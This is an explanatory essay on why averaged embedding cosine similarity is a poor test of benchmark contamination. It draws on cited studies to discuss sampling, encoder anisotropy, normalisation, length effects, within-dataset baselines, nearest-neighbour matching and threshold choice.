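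The resulting scores were mostly between 0.1 and 0.4, whether or not the two benchmarks belonged to the same category, such as social science or medicine. Wu and colleagues conclude that embeddings distinguish poorly between kinds of benchmark, and that differently worded questions can still test the same ability. The second conclusion holds regardless of these scores, but the first is less secure because a handful of questions may be too few to show what a benchmark is about. The result is also weak evidence about the average over pairs, which embeds every question separately and so rarely reaches the length limit.

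For the second comparison, Wu and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the models' scores on each pair of benchmarks. This correlation is 1 when both benchmarks rank the models in the same order. It was high for almost every pair, and the highest values were often between benchmarks that shared a question format or came from the same collection. For example, MMLU's history tests correlated more strongly with its chemistry tests than with another history benchmark.

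For the third comparison, they developed "benchmark signatures" based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a piece of text. For each benchmark, they searched a large collection of web text for about 30 tokens whose perplexity across the 32 models best predicted the models' scores. They counted two benchmarks as overlapping if the models that had relatively high perplexity on one signature also had relatively high perplexity on the other.

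Signatures separated the categories better. Compared with the average overlap between categories, overlap was 42% higher within science and engineering and 41% higher within social science. It was 46% lower within the humanities, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the variety of countries and cultures those benchmarks cover. Choosing 30 tokens from nearly 17 million using 32 models could easily produce chance patterns, so they also predicted the scores of models left out of the fitting. The average error was 0.076 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.181 for guessing the mean. This is good evidence that signatures carry real information about performance, but it doesn't show that they would beat embeddings computed from all of the questions.

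### What a small sample misses

Size matching can leave out most of a dataset, which hardly affects the average similarity but makes copies much easier to miss. Hosseini and colleagues' samples left out about 98% of MedRedQA but only about two-thirds of HealthSearchQA.

Suppose that 100 of the benchmark questions each had exactly one copy in MedRedQA. Each copy would have a 1,077 in 51,000 chance of being in the sample, so the sample would contain about two copies on average, with roughly a 12% chance of containing none. If HealthSearchQA also contained one copy of each of those 100 questions, its sample would contain about 32 on average. A builder who saw two copies in one sample and 32 in the other might conclude that the benchmark overlaps far more with HealthSearchQA, even though both datasets contain 100 copies.

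The right sample for nearest-neighbour similarity therefore depends on its purpose. To find out which of two datasets is generally closer to the benchmark, a builder should compare random samples of equal size, preferably over many draws. Finding copies requires searching every available question, because a copy is as much a problem in a large dataset as in a small one.

Using the full datasets would take little computing power. Comparing all 1,077 benchmark questions with all 51,000 in MedRedQA takes about 55 million dot products, or about 95 million with the other two datasets included. At 1,024 numbers per embedding, that is around 100 billion multiplications, which an ordinary laptop can do in seconds or minutes. The MedRedQA vectors would take about 210 megabytes at standard precision. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), in which models write questions to test one another, scored 6.8 million pairs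 to screen those questions against public benchmarks, and kept the highest score for each question.

Embedding the questions is the larger expense. The full datasets contain about 88,000 questions, compared with 3,231 in the three samples, so a builder who pays for an encoder by the amount of text would pay roughly 27 times as much to embed the full datasets if the questions are of similar length. But the builder only has to embed them once. With the vectors stored, the builder can calculate the average without any sampling error, search the full datasets for copies, and draw as many size-matched samples as needed.

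## How low is a low score?

A benchmark builder who embeds every question can calculate the averaged similarity without sampling error and still not know whether the result is low. A score of 0.30 is well above the average for two random texts with some encoders and far below it with others. The score can be interpreted only by comparing it with other scores from the same encoder on the same kind of text.

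### Random pairs from one dataset

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Safe-Embed*, used eleven encoders to measure how similar random prompts are. They needed this measurement to compare fairly how well the encoders separate unsafe prompts from harmless ones. They drew 500 safe and 500 unsafe prompts from the public safety dataset BeaverTails, shuffled them and split them into two groups of 500. Then they averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs with one prompt from each group. That is 500 × 500 = 250,000 pairs, although the paper reports 25k.

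| Encoder | Average similarity | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| SBERT-all | 0.092 | 0.109 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.127 | 0.084 |
| LLM2vec-Llama3 | 0.480 | 0.067 |
| ST5-Base | 0.721 | 0.043 |

Every row uses the same prompts, so the differences come from the encoders. The calculation is the one benchmark builders use, except that both groups come from the same dataset. With SBERT-all, two random halves of one collection score 0.09. On an encoder like that, the scores of 0.06 to 0.12 that Baturova and colleagues report between sources would be normal even within a single source. The same caution applies to the range of 0.1 to 0.4 that Wu and colleagues found across 89 benchmarks.

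Hosseini and colleagues used text-embedding-3-large for their medical benchmark, so 0.127 is a rough baseline for their scores. Two random health questions would probably score higher than two random safety prompts, because they at least share a broad subject.

### Why unrelated texts score above zero

If an encoder spread its vectors evenly in all directions, two unrelated texts would have a similarity close to 0. Tacheny (2026) explains in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* that the typical deviation from 0 would be about 1/√d for vectors of d numbers. For 1,024 numbers, that is about 0.03. But real encoders crowd their vectors into a narrow cone, so all the vectors point partly in the same direction. Researchers call this anisotropy.

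The averaged similarity reflects this common direction because it equals the dot product of the two datasets' mean vectors. Two large random halves of one dataset have nearly the same mean, so their score is roughly the squared length of that mean. For the BeaverTails prompts, the mean vector has a length of about √0.721 = 0.85 with ST5-Base and √0.092 = 0.30 with SBERT-all.

Training choices help determine how high unrelated texts score. Developers often train encoders to give a matching text a higher similarity than many non-matching ones, and they divide the similarities by a number called the temperature before comparing them. Tacheny notes that the encoder E5 was trained with a temperature of 0.01, which turns a difference of 0.1 into a difference of 10. A match at 0.9 and a non-match at 0.8 are then already clearly separated, so training does little to push unrelated texts further apart.

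*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) used nineteen encoders to measure the similarity of random pairs of sentences from seven public datasets. The average was 0.016 for all-mpnet-base, 0.316 for BGE-base, 0.696 for E5-large and 0.996 for GPT-2, a language model not trained to compare texts.

An encoder with a high average similarity can still be good at judging which of two texts is closer to a third. Tacheny compared six encoders with human ratings of sentence pairs, and e5-base matched the human ranking best, with a rank correlation of 0.864, even though 82.6% of its similarities were 0.8 or higher. GPT-2 has a more serious problem. Parupudi found that one of the 768 numbers in its embeddings carries 41% of the variation between texts, so cosine similarity barely distinguishes them.

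The average also depends on the texts. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) reports 0.111 for mpnet and 0.520 for BGE on random pairs of comments, well above Parupudi's figures for encoders from the same families. The comments may have more in common than sentences from seven different datasets, but the two papers may also have used different versions of the encoders. Both papers tested encoders from 2024 or earlier. A builder who uses a newer one should measure its average with a few hundred texts of the right kind.

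### Rescaling the score

To remove this difference between encoders, Kim and colleagues use a formula that they credit to an earlier paper by Chiang and colleagues:

normalised similarity = (similarity − random mean) / (1 − random mean)

Random pairs then average 0, and identical texts still score 1. Because the formula is linear, a builder can apply it directly to an averaged similarity instead of to every pair. A raw score of 0.50 has three quite different meanings with three of the encoders:

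| Encoder | Calculation | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-large | (0.50 − 0.127) / (1 − 0.127) | 0.43 |
| LLM2vec-Llama3 | (0.50 − 0.480) / (1 − 0.480) | 0.04 |
| ST5-Base | (0.50 − 0.721) / (1 − 0.721) | −0.79 |

Two datasets with an average similarity of 0.50 would be far closer than random prompts under text-embedding-3-large, but about as close as random prompts under LLM2vec-Llama3. Under ST5-Base, 0.50 is five standard deviations below the average for a random pair, so an average that low would suggest a mistake in the code.

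Another experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that the formula works fairly well. They had GPT-4 write five safe versions of each of 939 unsafe prompts by changing a few words, and kept the similarity of the closest version. The normalised average was 0.682 with both SBERT-all and ST5-Base, whereas the raw averages, calculated back from it, are about 0.71 and 0.91. Across all eleven encoders, the normalised averages still ranged from 0.571 to 0.732, and Kim and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to what each encoder recognises.

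The formula fixes only two points on the scale, so the spread of scores still depends on the embedding model. After normalisation, the similarities of random pairs have a standard deviation of 0.10 with text-embedding-3-large and 0.15 with ST5-Base. Scores also depend on which random texts are used for the baseline. Any two collections of health questions will look close against a baseline of random web text, because both are about health. A builder who wants to know whether a medical benchmark differs from other medical datasets needs a baseline drawn from health questions.

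### Are cosine values arbitrary?

In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) raise a more basic objection. They study linear models of the kind used to recommend films. These models learn a vector for each user and each film, and predict a user's interest in a film from the dot product of their vectors.

Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their cosine similarity is 0. If we triple the first number in every film vector and divide the first number in every user vector by 3, a user (a, b) becomes (a/3, b), and their predicted interest in the first film is still a + b. But the films are now (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their dot product is 8 and each has length √10, so their cosine similarity is now 0.8.

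Under one common training objective, both versions are equally good solutions, so the similarity between the films depends on which one training reaches. Steck and colleagues show an extreme case in which a permitted rescaling gives every pair of different items a similarity of exactly 0. Under another common objective, all the best solutions give the same similarities.

The proof covers only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect similar or larger problems in deep models, which include text encoders, but don't demonstrate them. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the problem disappears when training keeps every vector at length 1, as it does for sentence-transformers, a widely used family of encoders. Stretching one coordinate would then break the length constraint. Rescaling the vectors after training doesn't help, because the stretching has already changed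 their directions. Steck and colleagues also list training on cosine similarity as a remedy, so they and Bouhsine partly agree.

The objection is therefore most serious for vectors from models not trained for cosine comparison. An encoder trained for it has a definite scale, but that scale still depends on the temperature and other training choices.

### Long posts and short searches

One person might type "ibuprofen with warfarin safe" into a search engine, while another asks the same question in a long r/AskDocs post that includes their age, weight, medical history and when their headache began. A doctor could give both the same answer, but an encoder processes the whole text, not just the question. Differences like this could affect how the search questions in HealthSearchQA and the Reddit posts in MedRedQA score against a benchmark.

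*Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* tests how text length affects similarity by cutting the same comments to different lengths. With BGE, the average similarity among the comments rose from 0.452 for the shortest versions to 0.612 for the longest. With DeBERTa, it rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. With mpnet, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with no clear pattern.

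The BGE figures also limit how similar the short and long versions can be to each other. The averages are squared lengths of mean vectors, so the means have lengths of √0.452 = 0.67 and √0.612 = 0.78. Even if both means pointed in the same direction, the score between short and long versions would be 0.67 × 0.78 ≈ 0.53. The same comments can thus score 0.45, at most 0.53, or 0.61, depending on how much of each comment the builder keeps. With BGE, a benchmark of short questions would tend to look more novel than one of long questions on the same subjects.

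Length may not be the direct cause. Many encoders average the vectors of all the tokens in a text, a step called pooling. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) argues that effects blamed on length may come from pooling a text whose meaning changes from sentence to sentence. To separate length from changes in meaning, it lengthens texts either by repeating one sentence up to ten times or by joining different sentences. Cutting a comment to ten words removes content as well as length, so the comment experiment can't show which one is responsible. The distinction makes little practical difference to a builder, since forum posts are usually both longer and more varied than search queries.

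*An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) concludes that length alone is unlikely to shift cosine similarity much. It correlated each number in the embedding with the paraphrase's relative length, using 4,410 examples of paragraphs and their paraphrases. The correlations centred on 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.2. However, if the embeddings were unrelated to length, 4,410 independent examples would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.015. Many weak correlations can also add up, because every number in the embedding contributes to the cosine. The experiment on comments is better evidence because it measured similarity directly, though its result for mpnet shows that some encoders are hardly affected by length.

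Format can matter in the same way. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) measures question similarity within and across datasets by embedding each question together with its answer options, so the same question has slightly different embeddings in its 4-option and 10-option versions. Hosseini and colleagues avoided this problem by embedding only the questions, but GPT-4 had corrected the language of their benchmark questions and not that of the Reddit posts.

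A builder can test for such effects by having a model reduce each forum post to a one-sentence question, then recalculating the score. If the score rises substantially, part of the original difference was probably due to style.

### Each dataset against itself

Within-dataset similarity gives an averaged score a natural point of comparison. The squared distance between the benchmark's mean vector **u** and the reference sample's mean vector **v** is

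‖**u** − **v**‖² = **u** · **u** + **v** · **v** − 2 **u** · **v**

The last dot product is the averaged similarity S(B, R). The other two are each dataset's average similarity to itself, which includes every question's similarity of 1 to itself. In the earlier example with two questions in each set, the means are (0.7, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.3), so the squared distance is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. The right-hand side gives the same value, 0.50 + 0.90 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08.

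For real datasets, it is better to leave out the self-pairs and use the within-dataset similarities W(B) and W(R):

gap = W(B) + W(R) − 2 S(B, R)

If both collections are random samples from the same source, the expected gap is zero. Two invented cases with the same averaged similarity show why the gap is more informative:

| | W(B) | W(R) | S(B, R) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
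| Case 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

In case 1, a benchmark question is almost as similar to a reference question as to another benchmark question. The low score reflects the variety within both datasets, or the encoder's scale, and gives little reason to call the benchmark different from the reference dataset. In case 2, the two datasets clearly differ.

The gap also removes most of the narrow cone's effect, because subtracting one mean from the other cancels the component they share. Encoders with a high random mean still have less room for differences, so a builder comparing gaps across encoders should divide each gap by 1 minus that encoder's random mean.

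Diao and colleagues compared their own training set with the public collection HH-RLHF, and each collection with itself. The gap is 0.4052 + 0.6099 − 2 × 0.3699 ≈ 0.28, and self-pairs barely affect it. On average, a prompt from either collection is more similar to others in its own collection than to prompts in the other. This is much better evidence that the collections differ than their cross-collection score of 0.3699 alone.

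None of Hosseini and colleagues' six scores measures similarity within a dataset. The three scores between reference datasets are a partial substitute. If HealthSearchQA and MASH-QA are as far from each other as the benchmark is from either, the benchmark is no more unusual than they are. Calculating the four within-dataset scores from the same embeddings would take seconds.

### Paraphrases and held-out questions

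A builder can also create a deliberate overlap and measure how high it scores. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *WebAggregator*, generated about 10,000 questions, most of them for training web research agents. To check that the training questions didn't overlap with GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, they had an LLM paraphrase the GAIA questions. They used the encoder Qwen3-Embedding-8B and two measures of shared wording to compare each paraphrase with its original, then did the same for 100,000 random pairs of a training question and a GAIA question. The paraphrases were far more similar to their originals than the questions in the random pairs were to each other, which Wang and colleagues call strong evidence that their dataset is free from GAIA contamination.

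The paraphrases are useful for showing what a high score looks like for an individual pair, but the comparison seems to set matched pairs against random ones. If the training set contained one paraphrase of every GAIA question, only about 10 of the 100,000 random pairs would match a question with its own paraphrase, and the overall distribution would look almost the same.

An averaged similarity for the paraphrased copy has to be computed in the same way as for the real reference dataset. If each of 1,077 questions has a similarity of 0.90 to its own paraphrase and 0.30 to every other paraphrase, the average over all pairs is 0.3006. The realistic high end is therefore close to the within-dataset similarity, far below 0.90.

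Held-out questions provide a similar baseline for the closest match. In *Releasing the Inner Jev*, Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained models to choose between given options and tested them on OpenDecisions, a new set of 2,352 questions. To measure how closely the test resembled the 261,561 training questions, they set aside 2,389 of them. They searched the rest for the closest match to each set-aside question and to each question in a slightly larger draft of OpenDecisions.

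| Questions | Median similarity of the closest match |
|---|---|
| OpenDecisions | 0.240 |
| Held-out training questions | 0.555 |
| Held-out training questions whose context appears nowhere else in the training data | 0.440 |

A score of 0.240 would be impossible to interpret on its own. The held-out questions show what the same search finds when questions come from the same source as the training data. All three rows use the same pool of candidates, so pool size can't explain the difference. Repeated contexts explain part of it, but even without them, the held-out questions are much closer to the training data than OpenDecisions is.

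Geuter and colleagues computed these similarities with TF-IDF rather than an encoder. TF-IDF gives a text one number per word, which is higher if the word is frequent in that text and rare in the collection. Two texts with no words in common have a similarity of 0 even if they mean the same thing, so the figures can't be compared with cosine similarities between embeddings. Geuter and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't rule out paraphrases, and that different wording doesn't mean the questions require new skills.

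The median can also hide a minority of questions that are closely related to the training questions. The same code generated 599 of the OpenDecisions questions, about a quarter, and 28,442 of the training questions. When Geuter and colleagues trained their largest model without those 28,442 questions, its score on OpenDecisions fell by 1.8 points.

### A scale made for human ratings

*Lost in the Noise* instead uses an outside standard. It treats the 24.1% similarity between its training questions and its benchmark, NoisyBench, as low because Cer and colleagues (2017) supposedly consider values in that range unrelated. Cer and colleagues describe a competition in which programs predicted how similar people would find two sentences, on a scale from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 5. A score of 1 means the sentences are on the same topic but not equivalent. If 24.1% is a position on that scale,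 it corresponds to 1.2, which is closer to "same topic" than to "unrelated".

But a raw cosine can't be read as a rating on that scale. Tacheny compared cosines with human ratings from the same line of work, converted to run from 0 to 1. Sentence pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 with one encoder and 0.189 with another. People rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or higher, while 17.5% passed a cosine threshold of 0.8 with all-mpnet and 84.5% passed it with gte-base.

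Tacheny shows that a builder can convert cosines into ratings by fitting an increasing curve for each encoder to pairs that people have rated. After this calibration, the average difference between scores and ratings, measured in groups of pairs with similar scores, was between 0.013 and 0.039 for all six encoders. But the converted scores no longer matched the human ratings on two datasets whose raters had different instructions.

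One of Tacheny's results does support the reading in *Lost in the Noise*. All six encoders overestimated similarity, so a cosine of 0.24 for a single pair would probably correspond to a human rating of 0.24 or lower. But the 24.1% figure describes two collections. People would also give low ratings to most random pairs of questions from the same benchmark, because two different questions rarely mean the same thing. A low average rating therefore can't show that two collections are unrelated.

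The paper doesn't name the encoder behind the 0.241 figure either. Using Kim and colleagues' baselines, that score would normalise to 0.13 with text-embedding-3-large, slightly more similar than random prompts, and to −0.46 with LLM2vec-Llama3, much less similar. The paper also reports similarities for the distractors it adds to the questions: 15.1% for random documents, 17.3% for random chats and 31.4% for passages written to resemble the question. The questions fall between the random material and the passages, but most of the distractors are more than 12,000 tokens long, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of content from that of length.

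The average similarity among NoisyBench's own questions would be a better comparison. That average could easily be low because the benchmark combines eleven datasets that range from competition mathematics to airline customer service. If it were also about 24%, the training questions would be as similar to the benchmark's questions, on average, as those questions are to one another.

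## Can the average reveal copied questions?

A reference dataset could contain an exact copy of every benchmark question and still have a low averaged similarity to the benchmark. Each copy adds one high value to about a million others, so the average hardly changes. To find copies, a benchmark builder has to look for the closest match to each question.

### How far copies move the average

Suppose the benchmark and the reference sample each have n questions, and a typical pair has a similarity of s. Now replace k of the reference questions with exact copies of k different benchmark questions. Each copy forms one pair with its original, and that pair's similarity rises from s to 1. If all the other pairs keep their values, the sum of the similarities rises by k(1 − s). The score divides this sum by n², so it rises by

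k(1 − s) / n²

In the medical comparison by Hosseini and colleagues, n is 1,077. If a tenth of the benchmark questions had copies in the sample, k would be 108. With a typical similarity of 0.2, the shift would be 108 × 0.8 / 1,159,929, or about 0.00007. The standard error from random sampling, 0.0015 in the earlier example, is 20 times as large. Copying all 1,077 questions would add only 0.0007. Raising the score by 0.01 would take about 14,500 copies, over 13 times the number of questions in the benchmark.

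Holding the other pairs fixed is a simplification. Each copy also takes the place of a reference question that had its own similarities to the rest of the benchmark. The copy's similarities to those questions average about W(B), the benchmark's within-dataset similarity, instead of the original score S. Including them gives an expected shift of

(k / n)(W(B) − S) + k(1 − W(B)) / n²

With W(B) at 0.50 and S at 0.30, the 108 copies would raise the score by about 0.02, which a builder might notice. But 108 new questions from the same users would raise it by almost exactly as much, because the copying itself accounts for only 0.00005 of the rise. The builder therefore couldn't tell the two cases apart.

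### A benchmark against its own copy

The extreme case is a reference dataset that is a full copy of the benchmark. Like any large dataset compared with itself, it scores only slightly above the benchmark's within-dataset similarity:

S(B, B) = W(B) + (1 − W(B)) / n

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report figures in *SciResearcher* that show how low this score can be. They generated biology and chemistry questions to train a research agent, then compared them with the three benchmarks they used to test it. One benchmark is a set of 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts. These 149 questions have an average similarity of only 0.078 to one another, so a full copy of the set would score 0.078 + 0.922/149 ≈ 0.084.

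A training set made up entirely of the exam questions would have scored 0.084 on average against the exam. The conceptual questions in the actual training set, which ask about scientific findings rather than calculations, scored higher, averaging 0.096 against the three benchmarks. This comparison is rough because the figure for the exam alone may be lower than 0.096. Even so, nobody could identify the full copy from its score, because different benchmarks in the study averaged nearly the same, 0.080, against one another.

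### A lower average with more close matches

The average can also rank two datasets in the wrong order. In *LiteLMGuard*, Nakka, Dani and colleagues (2025) built a filter that runs on a phone and decides whether a small language model should answer a prompt. They trained it on their own dataset and tested it on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench and 120 from Behaviors, both public collections. To check for overlap, they compared every test prompt with every prompt in their own dataset.

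| | AdvBench | Behaviors |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity | 0.130 | 0.120 |
| Pairs compared | 122,000 | 292,800 |
| Pairs of moderate similarity | 7.9% | 7.4% |
| Pairs of high similarity | 26 | 124 |
| High-similarity pairs per 10,000 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Similarity of the closest pair | 0.837 | 0.976 |

Behaviors is slightly less similar to the training data on average, but it has twice the rate of high-similarity pairs, and its closest pair is almost identical. If the 124 pairs have a similarity of about 0.8, they raise the average by only 0.0003.

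Nakka and colleagues don't state the cutoff for "high" or name the encoder, but their other results point to a cutoff of 0.7. They applied the same three labels to similarities from TF-IDF, the word-counting method. The closest AdvBench pair had a TF-IDF similarity of 0.697 and wasn't labeled high, while the closest Behaviors pair scored 0.712 and was. The TF-IDF cutoff must therefore lie between those two values, and they probably used the same cutoff for embeddings.

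The standard deviation doesn't reveal the close matches either. It is 0.117 for Behaviors. If the similarities were normally distributed with that standard deviation and a mean of 0.120, the expected number of pairs above 0.7 would be about 0.1 out of 292,800. The actual number is 124, assuming that 0.7 is the cutoff, though some of these pairs may be ordinary requests on the same subject rather than copies.

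Nakka and colleagues conclude that the test sets differ from their training data and that the filter generalises to unseen prompts. The number of pairs is not enough to support this, because it doesn't show how many test prompts have a close match. The 124 pairs could involve all 120 test prompts, which would make the whole test suspect, or a single test prompt that resembles 124 training prompts, which would hardly matter.

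When the requests were undisguised, the filter caught 96.67% of the Behaviors prompts and 88% of the AdvBench prompts. Overlap would tend to produce this pattern, since Behaviors has more close matches. But the filter missed only 4 of 120 Behaviors prompts and 6 of 50 AdvBench prompts, and the Behaviors prompts may be easier to recognise. Scoring prompts that have a close match separately from those that don't would be more informative.

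### Matching question by question

A builder who wants to find copies can keep the same embeddings and change what happens next:

1. Embed every question in the benchmark and in the full reference dataset, since a sample would leave out most copies.
2. For each benchmark question, find the five or so closest reference questions and record the highest similarity.
3. Report how these highest similarities are distributed, including the median, the 99th percentile and the maximum.
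4. Choose a threshold and report the share of benchmark questions with a match above it.
5. Read the closest pairs, together with their answers, and continue down the list until duplicates become rare.

Keeping several neighbours helps because the closest one may share most of the question's wording but have a different meaning, while a true rewording ranks second or third.

The table shows how copying affects the measures when both sides have 1,077 questions. It assumes that similarities follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and that copying changes only the similarity between a copy and its original.

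| Measure | No copies | 5 copies | 108 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged similarity | 0.20000 | 0.20000 | 0.20007 |
| Mean similarity of the closest match | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| 99th percentile of the closest match | 0.63 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Highest similarity | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Share of questions with a match above 0.9 | 0% | 0.5% | 10% |

The mean of the closest matches is much more sensitive than the averaged similarity, but five copies still don't change it noticeably. The 99th percentile barely changes either, because five questions are less than 1% of the benchmark. The maximum rises to 1 with a single copy but doesn't show whether there are more, so a builder also needs the share of questions whose closest match is above a threshold.

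Copied questions should be measured as a share of the benchmark's questions. If 108 of these also appeared in MedRedQA, they would make up 10% of the benchmark but only 0.2% of MedRedQA's 51,000 questions.

### What a share can rule out

The number of test questions that have a match also limits how much those matches could have raised a score. *VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) collected 230,000 conversations between people and models that can interpret images. A model trained on 100,000 of these scored 43.0 on MMMU, a benchmark of questions about images. The same starting model scored 27.9 after training on 100,000 examples from another dataset.

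Users might have pasted MMMU questions into the chat, so Chou and colleagues found the closest benchmark question to each user question. They counted a match when the similarity was 0.8 or higher, which they took to mean a minor rephrasing. They found 47 matches for MMMU, or 0.4% of the benchmark. Even if training on these had taken the model from getting them all wrong to getting them all right, that would explain only about 0.4 points of the 15-point difference, assuming the matches are spread evenly over the questions used for the score.

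An averaged similarity can't provide a limit like this. But the limit depends on the search having found the overlap. Chou and colleagues embedded only the text, so they would miss a user who uploaded an MMMU image with a differently worded question. They may also have counted two questions as a match when the text was similar but the images were different.

They found 23 matches for MMMU Pro, a harder version of MMMU. Their table lists these as 1.3% of the benchmark and 0.01% of the conversations. Only the benchmark percentage is useful for judging a test score.

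In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the share of prompts above a similarity threshold to show that their dataset was new. The dataset contains 58,928 prompts for training and testing filters that detect harmful requests, especially in finance, medicine and law. They counted a prompt as overlapping if its closest match in an existing safety dataset had a similarity above 0.9.

| Existing dataset | Share of the new prompts with a match |
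|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 5.1% |
| SALAD-Bench | 5.7% |
| BeaverTails | 18.6% |

The BeaverTails figure amounts to about 11,000 prompts. Choi and colleagues attribute the overlap to HH-RLHF, the public collection of attacks written by people, because both datasets include prompts from it. An unexpectedly high share can help a builder find the reason for an overlap. Looking up the matched prompts in HH-RLHF would confirm the explanation.

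They infer from the two lower figures that about 95% of their dataset is unique material on specialised subjects. But only 22,182 of the prompts (38%) come from the three specialised fields, and the rest come from public chat logs and existing safety datasets. Separate shares for the specialised prompts would support the claim better, and would probably be lower, since those prompts don't come from HH-RLHF.

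These shares also don't measure contamination of the tests. Choi and colleagues evaluated their filter on the BeaverTails test set, among others. To find out whether training had exposed the filter to that test, they would need the share of BeaverTails test prompts with a close match in their training data, but the 18.6% is the share of their training prompts with a close match in BeaverTails.

### Retraining without the close matches

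Even a correct share doesn't show whether the overlap affected the results. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, addressed this by retraining. Their model judges whether an action that an AI agent is about to take, such as sending a message or changing a file, is safe. For each test example, they searched the training data for the closest match, first by the user's instruction and then by the descriptions of the agent's tools. These are the results for the first 3,000 training examples and two of the benchmarks:

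| Text compared | Benchmark | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum | Share at 0.90 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | TS-Bench-Dojo | 0.646 | 0.811 | 0.811 | 0% |
| Instructions | TS-Bench-Harm | 0.688 | 0.881 | 0.892 | 0% |
| Tool descriptions | TS-Bench-Dojo | 0.867 | 0.915 | 0.932 | 15.3% |
| Tool descriptions | TS-Bench-Harm | 0.872 | 0.916 | 0.916 | 9.4% |

Zheng and colleagues also measured how close each training example is to its nearest neighbour in the training set. The average similarity was 0.777 for instructions and 0.897 for tool descriptions. The test instructions are therefore clearly further from the training data than training instructions are from one another. The test tool descriptions are almost as close to the training data as training tool descriptions are to one another.

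In two of the rows, the 99th percentile equals the maximum, so at least 1% of the test examples share the top value, probably because the benchmark uses the same instruction or set of tools in many examples. A builder whose benchmark repeats material like this should count each distinct question once.

To test whether the similar tools had helped, Zheng and colleagues removed every training example that included a tool whose description had a similarity above 0.90 to any benchmark tool. This left 2,814 of the 3,000 examples. They then trained a second model from the same starting point with the same settings.

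| Benchmark | Accuracy with all examples | Accuracy without close tool matches |
|---|---|---|
| TS-Bench-Dojo | 91.3% | 94.3% |
| TS-Bench-Harm | 73.8% | 71.4% |
| ATBench | 64.1% | 67.2% |
| R-Judge | 87.4% | 90.6% |

If the model had relied on the matching tools, its accuracy should have dropped without them. Accuracy rose on three benchmarks and fell on one, which suggests that the closest matches made little difference. But each version was trained only once, and changes of two or three points could be due to chance. Retraining the model several times, each time with a different random set of 186 examples removed, would show how large such changes usually are.

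The cutoff also left a lot of similar material in place. Before filtering, nearly 99% of the TS-Bench-Dojo examples had a match of 0.80 or higher for their tool descriptions, and most of those matches were below 0.90. The experiment therefore shows little about the effect of merely similar tools. It also covers only the first stage of training, while the finished model went through a second stage with 4,000 more examples.

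Zheng and colleagues, in *SciResearcher*, didn't retrain, but they did report the average and the closest matches side by side:

| | Training questions and benchmarks | Different benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all pairs | 0.096 | 0.080 |
| Average of the closest matches | 0.272 | 0.259 |

The training questions here are the conceptual ones. Their closest matches are only slightly closer than those between separate benchmarks. This is fairly good evidence against widespread copying but weaker evidence against a few copies, because one exact copy in a benchmark of 149 questions would raise the average of the closest matches by only about 0.005.

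The paper therefore also counts near-duplicates, and finds no pair with a similarity score of 0.80 or above. This makes verbatim copies very unlikely, but the method could easily miss rewordings, because 30% of the score comes from TF-IDF, which depends on shared words, and only 70% from embeddings. If the score is a weighted sum, as the description suggests, a rewording that shares no words with the original can't score above 0.70, even with an embedding similarity of 1. A pair with an embedding similarity of 0.95 would still need a TF-IDF similarity of 0.45 to reach 0.80.

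### Why thresholds don't carry over

The thresholds in these papers range from about 0.7 to 0.9. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) chose 0.77 for *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. They found that this value worked well for identifying questions that were too similar. It removed 224 of the 3,095 questions remaining at that stage.

The 0.77 threshold was chosen for Google's Gemini Embeddings and would be useless with some other encoders. With ST5-Base, it is only 1.1 standard deviations above the average similarity that Kim and colleagues measured for random prompts, so about 13% of random pairs would exceed it if similarities were normally distributed. With text-embedding-3-large, it is more than seven standard deviations above the random average.

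A threshold of 0.9 has the same problem. With ST5-Base, roughly 16 in a million random pairs would exceed it, so in a search through 51,000 reference questions, more than half of all benchmark questions would have a match by chance. The normal curve is unreliable this far from the mean, but the example shows why a builder can't take even a high threshold from another paper.

With other encoders, a threshold of 0.9 is so strict that it misses many close matches. The slightly edited prompts from Kim and colleagues had an average similarity of about 0.91 with ST5-Base and about 0.71 with SBERT-all, so the threshold would catch many of them with ST5-Base but probably very few with SBERT-all.

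Similarity thresholds may not carry over between kinds of text either. *StepGuard* (Zheng et al.) used the same encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, for instructions and tool descriptions. The similarity between a TS-Bench-Dojo example and its closest match averaged 0.646 for instructions and 0.867 for tool descriptions, so a score of 0.90 would be well above average for an instruction but only slightly above average for a tool description.

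The right threshold also depends on what the builder does with the questions above it. Haas and colleagues wanted a varied benchmark, and losing a few acceptable questions did little harm. A builder who reports the share of questions above the threshold as contamination has more reason to avoid false matches. A builder who reads every flagged pair can set a low threshold and remove the false matches by hand.

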